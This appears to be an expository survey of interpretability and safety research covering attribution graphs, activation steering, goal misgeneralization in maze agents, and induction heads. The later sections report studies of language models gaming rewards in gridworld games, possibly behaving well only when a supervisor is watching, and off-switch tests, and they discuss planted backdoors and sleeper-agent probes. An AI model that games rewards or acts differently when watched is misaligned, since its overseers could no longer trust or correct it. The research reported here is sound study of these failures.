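Another reply is to question the requirements themselves. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual requirements tend to force methods into similar answers. Agreement between two heatmaps may therefore reflect shared assumptions rather than independent confirmation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them with every map.

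Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then running the model many times with the relevant input changed. Atrey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Atari, treating heatmaps as a source of hypotheses to test.

### From words to internal features

Attribution methods have since moved inside the network. An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to an output and how they affected one another. (Some researchers also use the name for graphs of words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, scores how much each token that a model writes depends on all the earlier ones.)

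To build a graph of features, researchers train transcoders on the model, run it on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature directly adds to the later ones. In the simplest case, where both features are at the same token, the contribution is

z (d · e)

where z is the first feature's activation, d is the direction it adds to the model's activations, and e is the direction the second feature responds to. If z is 3 and d · e is 0.5, the first feature contributes 1.5. Researchers keep the most influential features, label them and group those with similar meanings.

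The final step is an intervention. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". They changed the features their graphs identified and compared the results with changes to random features. Setting random features to zero sometimes hurt performance too, so that test alone would have been weak evidence. But multiplying features for the planned word improved the models' choices, and multiplying random features didn't.

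This approach solves some of the problems with heatmaps. A heatmap shows where something important is but not what the model computed from it, which is why highlighting the score in Amidar explained so little. A graph can separate a feature for "accountant" from a feature for "say an" at the same token. The contributions it shows between features are also exact under the method's assumptions, so they don't depend on how the output responds to a tiny change in a pixel or word.

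*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares the two approaches on real mistakes by language models and sorts the mistakes into those that an input heatmap explains, those that only an attribution graph explains, and those that neither explains. In one example, the word "comma" in the instructions was essential to the correct output. The heatmap gave the word clear negative relevance in a 4-billion-parameter model that behaved correctly, but not in a 0.6-billion-parameter model that failed. This difference plausibly explains the failure, but the explanation still needs to be tested, for example by rewording that part of the instructions.

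The calculations in an attribution graph are exact only if researchers hold fixed the model's attention patterns and some of its internal scaling, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. Transcoders can miss some features, and researchers can mislabel others. Each graph also describes only one prompt.

Unnatural inputs also remain a problem. Multiplying a feature by five can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Copying activations from a run on a different text, as some of the experiments on rhyme did, uses values that the model produces naturally but may combine them in ways that never occur.

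## What small testbeds can and cannot show

A toy testbed is a small environment or model that researchers build to isolate one question. They can use it to prove that something is possible, to develop a method, or to check a method against a known answer. A testbed that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for the others.

### What one counterexample proves

A single CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was enough to disprove the general claim that an agent trained on a correct reward will learn the intended goal. Anyone who argues that a correct reward will give a foundation model the right goal therefore has to explain why foundation models are different.

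A counterexample shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in more than 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The network is a good example of goal misgeneralization even though it usually does what its designers wanted.

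The failure rate also depends on the choice of mazes, so even this one agent has no single rate. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, the researchers correctly predicted 82.4% of the time whether the agent would reach the cheese. A test set with the cheese nearer or further away would have given a different rate.

Trott points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, since developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes. Researchers can't solve this problem by training more small agents.

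### From a cheese vector to steering language models

Activation steering is the best example of a method that researchers developed partly on a game agent and then used on language models. About halfway through a network trained to reach cheese in a maze, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location. Raising one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more effectively, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

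They then tried a method that didn't require finding the right channels. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted one list of activations from the other to get a "cheese vector":

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

The researchers steered the agent during play by adding the vector v, scaled by α, to its activations. With α = −1, the agent became much less likely to head for the cheese where the routes split, but α = +1 had no effect. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. This may explain the asymmetry, since an agent that can already see the cheese gains little from a second signal that it is there. It also suggests that the vector represented where the cheese was, not how much the agent wanted it. Turner, who supervised the project, recalled that the vector had given good results at only one layer.

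Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied the same subtraction to pairs of prompts. To make a language model more affectionate, they subtracted its activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love", multiplied the difference by a constant and added the result to the model's activations while it read a new prompt. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, a vector for weddings put wedding-related words into more than 90% of the model's continuations at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it. Steering helped less on a practical task, reducing a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, with some loss of fluency, and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3.

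The team described the maze results online before it steered language models, although the language-model paper came out in August 2023 and the maze paper in October. Three people worked on both papers, and the language-model paper cites the maze work as a reason to expect steering to work best in the middle layers.

However, the maze experiment was only one source of the idea. Turner and colleagues credit Subramani and colleagues, who steered language models in 2022 with vectors they found by optimization, and image researchers who had added "smile" vectors to pictures of faces years earlier. Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method for making language models more truthful. The maze experiment showed that simple subtraction could be enough, but researchers would probably have developed language-model steering without it.

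Later work made the method less dependent on a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the activation differences over many pairs of good and bad examples of a behaviour, such as factual and made-up answers, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt.

The steering method therefore carried over to language models, although prompting has since steered them better in at least one comparison. The mechanism didn't have to transfer for the method to work. Even among small agents, the cheese channels don't seem to be general. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that had several goals but no such specialized channels, yet adding a constant to every activation in one channel could still redirect it completely.

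### Checking a method against a known answer

When a method finds nothing in a language model, either the method failed or there was nothing to find. A testbed with a known answer can distinguish between the two, as the chess and Othello boards did for sparse autoencoders.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets of 20 types. A known algorithm can predict the closing brackets. Given the string "([{}", the first layer computes the nesting depth of each bracket, here 1, 2, 3 and 3. The innermost pair is complete, so the string is now at depth 2. The second layer locates the most recent bracket at that depth, "[", and predicts "]". The trained networks seemed to have learned a similar algorithm.

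Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in a network's second layer this way and checked whether the network still made the same predictions. Four dimensions were enough for almost perfect agreement on familiar bracket structures, but the simplified network often diverged from the original on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still nearly always right. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have wrongly predicted that the original couldn't generalize.

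A different simplification had the opposite fault and would have made the original network look more capable than it was. When the team made the second layer attend to only one bracket at a time, the simplified network did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

Larger models trained to predict Java code showed similar gaps when tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger where the model had to use one particular feature precisely, as in matching brackets, than where many nearby clues helped. This matters for safety because people want explanations that predict what a model will do in new situations, and an explanation that passes every test on familiar data can still fail there.

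A testbed with a known answer is more useful for exposing a bad method than for certifying a good one, because a method that passes may still fail in a model with far more features. A method that fails on an easy case probably won't work on a hard one, but failure isn't conclusive either. Generating images to excite a neuron failed in CoinRun but worked on photograph classifiers.

### Giving the old safety games to language models

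The most direct way to check whether a testbed still works is to run the new systems on it. In 2017, Leike and colleagues published AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small games for reinforcement-learning agents. Some of the games have a visible reward that the agent can learn from and a hidden score that measures whether it did what the designers intended.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the boards into text and had language models play them. The prompt gave a model the board, its own symbol, the four possible moves and its recent history, but not the goal, the rewards or what the other symbols meant.

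In Absent Supervisor, the short route crosses a square where the agent is punished only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the punishment either way. The game is meant to catch agents that behave well only when watched. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao interpret gaps like this as specification gaming.

But they also report that all four large models they tested preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. A model that always crosses the square will have a higher visible score than hidden score, because the visible score leaves out some punishments. GPT-5-mini also had no way of knowing that the square carried a punishment. Its result is therefore weak evidence that it exploited the supervisor's absence.

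The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games, rewarding them only with the visible score. Before training, the models did so badly that they showed no comparable gap. These are the results for Absent Supervisor, where the best possible score is roughly 40:

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the game | 28.09 | 13.39 |
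| Qwen2.5 7B, trained (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | about 40 | about 25 |

The 14-billion-parameter model probably learned to go around the square when watched but kept crossing it when unwatched. It could hardly have come so close to the maximum visible reward if the supervisor was still punishing it, yet its hidden score was about 15 points lower. Çağatan and Zhao instead describe it as stuck in the same exploit as the smaller models. If it did learn to behave differently when watched, training produced the failure that the game was designed to catch, which GPT-5-mini hadn't shown. The evidence is tentative because the team ran out of money to finish training this model.

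Training didn't fix Boat Race either. In this game, an agent should complete laps of a track but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth, which earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without being told to and earned a visible reward of 24.07. Because both strategies earned almost the same visible reward, training on it did little to favor completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao also tried assigning credit to individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and a bonus for randomness, but none of these solved the problem in the games where it was tested.

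A good score can be misleading too. Safe Interruptibility tests whether an agent avoids or disables its off switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score of 41.27, but its written reasoning showed it didn't know it could be interrupted. It mistook the off switch for an item to collect, walked straight into it and, after being shut down, concluded that it must have picked the item up.

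Distributional Shift also measured something different in language models. The game was designed to test whether an agent that has learned to avoid lava in one place can cope when the lava moves. The language models hadn't trained on the original layout, so for them nothing had shifted, and the game mostly measured how well they could read a map made of letters. In one failure, GPT-5-mini miscounted the columns of text and moved up into the lava, thinking it was below a gap. All the Qwen2.5 models did learn to solve this game with training.

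An old test may measure something different in a new kind of system. These games were built for agents that start with no knowledge and learn the rules from reward. A language model already has assumptions about what the letters on a board mean, and those assumptions may raise or lower its score. Çağatan and Zhao discovered only by reading the models' reasoning that the best score on interruptibility came from a misunderstanding.

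### Five ways for a mechanism to be the same

Comparing mechanisms is harder than comparing scores, because two networks can match in some respects and not in others. Trott lists five ways in which a component of one language model might correspond to a component of another:

- Functional: it does the same job.
- Developmental: it appears at a similar point in training.
- Positional: it is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
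- Relational: it interacts with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: it corresponds to a similar region or structure among the model's weights.

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary, but each further match makes it more convincing that the mechanism is really the same.

He tested two of the five on attention heads that focus on the previous token. For each head, he averaged the attention A that each token i pays to the token before it, over a sentence of n tokens:

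R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Trott did this at 16 points in the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, using four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and nine random seeds for each size. Such heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. He measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the output, so he hasn't shown that they all have the same function.

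Several of these comparisons make little sense between a game agent and a language model. Nobody can say how many steps of Sokoban equal a billion tokens, and a convolutional network has no attention heads to locate. The functional and relational comparisons still work. Planning in Sokoban agents roughly matches planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku functionally, but not relationally.

### Mechanisms that small and large transformers share

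Induction heads are the best evidence that a mechanism found in a tiny model can also appear in a huge one. They continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that the model predicts "Lovelace" next.

This takes two steps. First, one attention head marks each token with information about the token before it, so "Lovelace" is marked as following "Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", the induction head finds the token marked this way, "Lovelace", and copies it. The first step is necessary because attention compares tokens separately and otherwise has no information about which ones were neighbours.

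In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda says he and his colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in transformers with two layers, then in models with up to 13 billion parameters. He later looked informally at Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and found them there too. Trott considers induction heads a good match in four of his five respects, all except the configurational one.

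In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for whole circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To check that each circuit carried out the task, they replaced the activations outside it with activations from a sentence that called for the opposite answer.

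The algorithm for this task was similar across model sizes, although larger models used larger circuits. It also remained stable during training, even when different attention heads took over parts of it. A researcher who had studied only a small model would have identified the correct steps but underestimated how many components carried them out in a larger model.

This is encouraging for research on small transformers, but it is much weaker evidence about game agents. All the Pythia models have the same basic design and learned from the same text. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks easy enough for small models, which excludes any ability that appears only in large ones. Induction heads were also a favorable case for transfer, because copying earlier patterns helps any model trained to predict text. A maze agent differs from these models in architecture and training signal, and it does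 not predict text.

### The dispute over toy models

Nanda is also one of the better-known critics of toy research. In the same interview, he complained about people who form elegant hypotheses using toy models and write detailed research proposals without planning to check those hypotheses in real language models. He called this "a really crucial mistake" because real models are much messier. But he also described induction heads, which researchers did check in real models, as one of the best vindications of studying tiny models.

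Nanda has since moved further from toy work. His team has turned to practical safety problems, a change he explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes a related complaint about researchers who choose toy problems only to illustrate a method and hope that somebody else will use it for something important.

The defence of studying small models is that they are the only ones people can study thoroughly. *The pea the mouse and the LLM* calls them the field's "first proper laboratory". If researchers train a small network to compute a logical formula, they can check whether it learned the formula's natural structure or a shortcut, and whether other networks learn the same thing. The essay concedes that some phenomena appear only at scale, but argues that this doesn't weaken the case for studying small models.

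Small testbeds take less compute and make experiments easier to repeat. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found their one unusual maze agent in 512 only because they could retrain so many times. Çağatan and Zhao trained three copies of their 7-billion-parameter model on each game, so they would almost certainly have missed a failure that rare.

Another advantage of small testbeds is control. In the Atari experiments, researchers could move objects in the game itself instead of blurring the screen. But control can also make a hypothesis look better than it is, because researchers choose which features a toy network receives or where the coin goes, and the result may depend on that choice. For example, Elhage and colleagues chose mostly independent features, which may explain why their networks packed unrelated features together more than the neurons of large models seem to.

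As critics point out, a toy result is only a hypothesis about large models until someone tests it there. Toy studies can still be useful. The researchers who found induction heads knew exactly what to look for in larger models, and they could have failed to find it. A toy study is much less useful if it makes no prediction that tests on a larger model could disprove.

### Language models with a fault planted on purpose

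Instead of game agents, researchers can study small language models that they deliberately train to misbehave. These models still need little enough compute to train repeatedly, and they share their architecture, pretraining and use of language with large foundation models. Researchers can also use them to test remedies that don't apply to a maze agent, such as inoculation prompting.

These models differ in how much of the fault the researchers planted. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the refusals directly, whereas Mishra and colleagues planted only a coincidence, which was that the correct answer always appeared in the same position. The second design provides better evidence about what reinforcement learning produces when the reward is ambiguous.

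Neither design can show how often such faults arise in ordinary training, and nor can game agents. A better way to find out is to search models that developers trained for other reasons, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3.

A planted fault is most useful for testing detection methods, because the researchers know which models have it and what triggers it. But it may be unusually easy to find. The linear probe that recognized triggered sleeper agents detected a behaviour that training had tied to a specific trigger. A fault that arises by accident may have many partial causes and no clear trigger, so a probe that detects the planted fault almost perfectly could still miss it.
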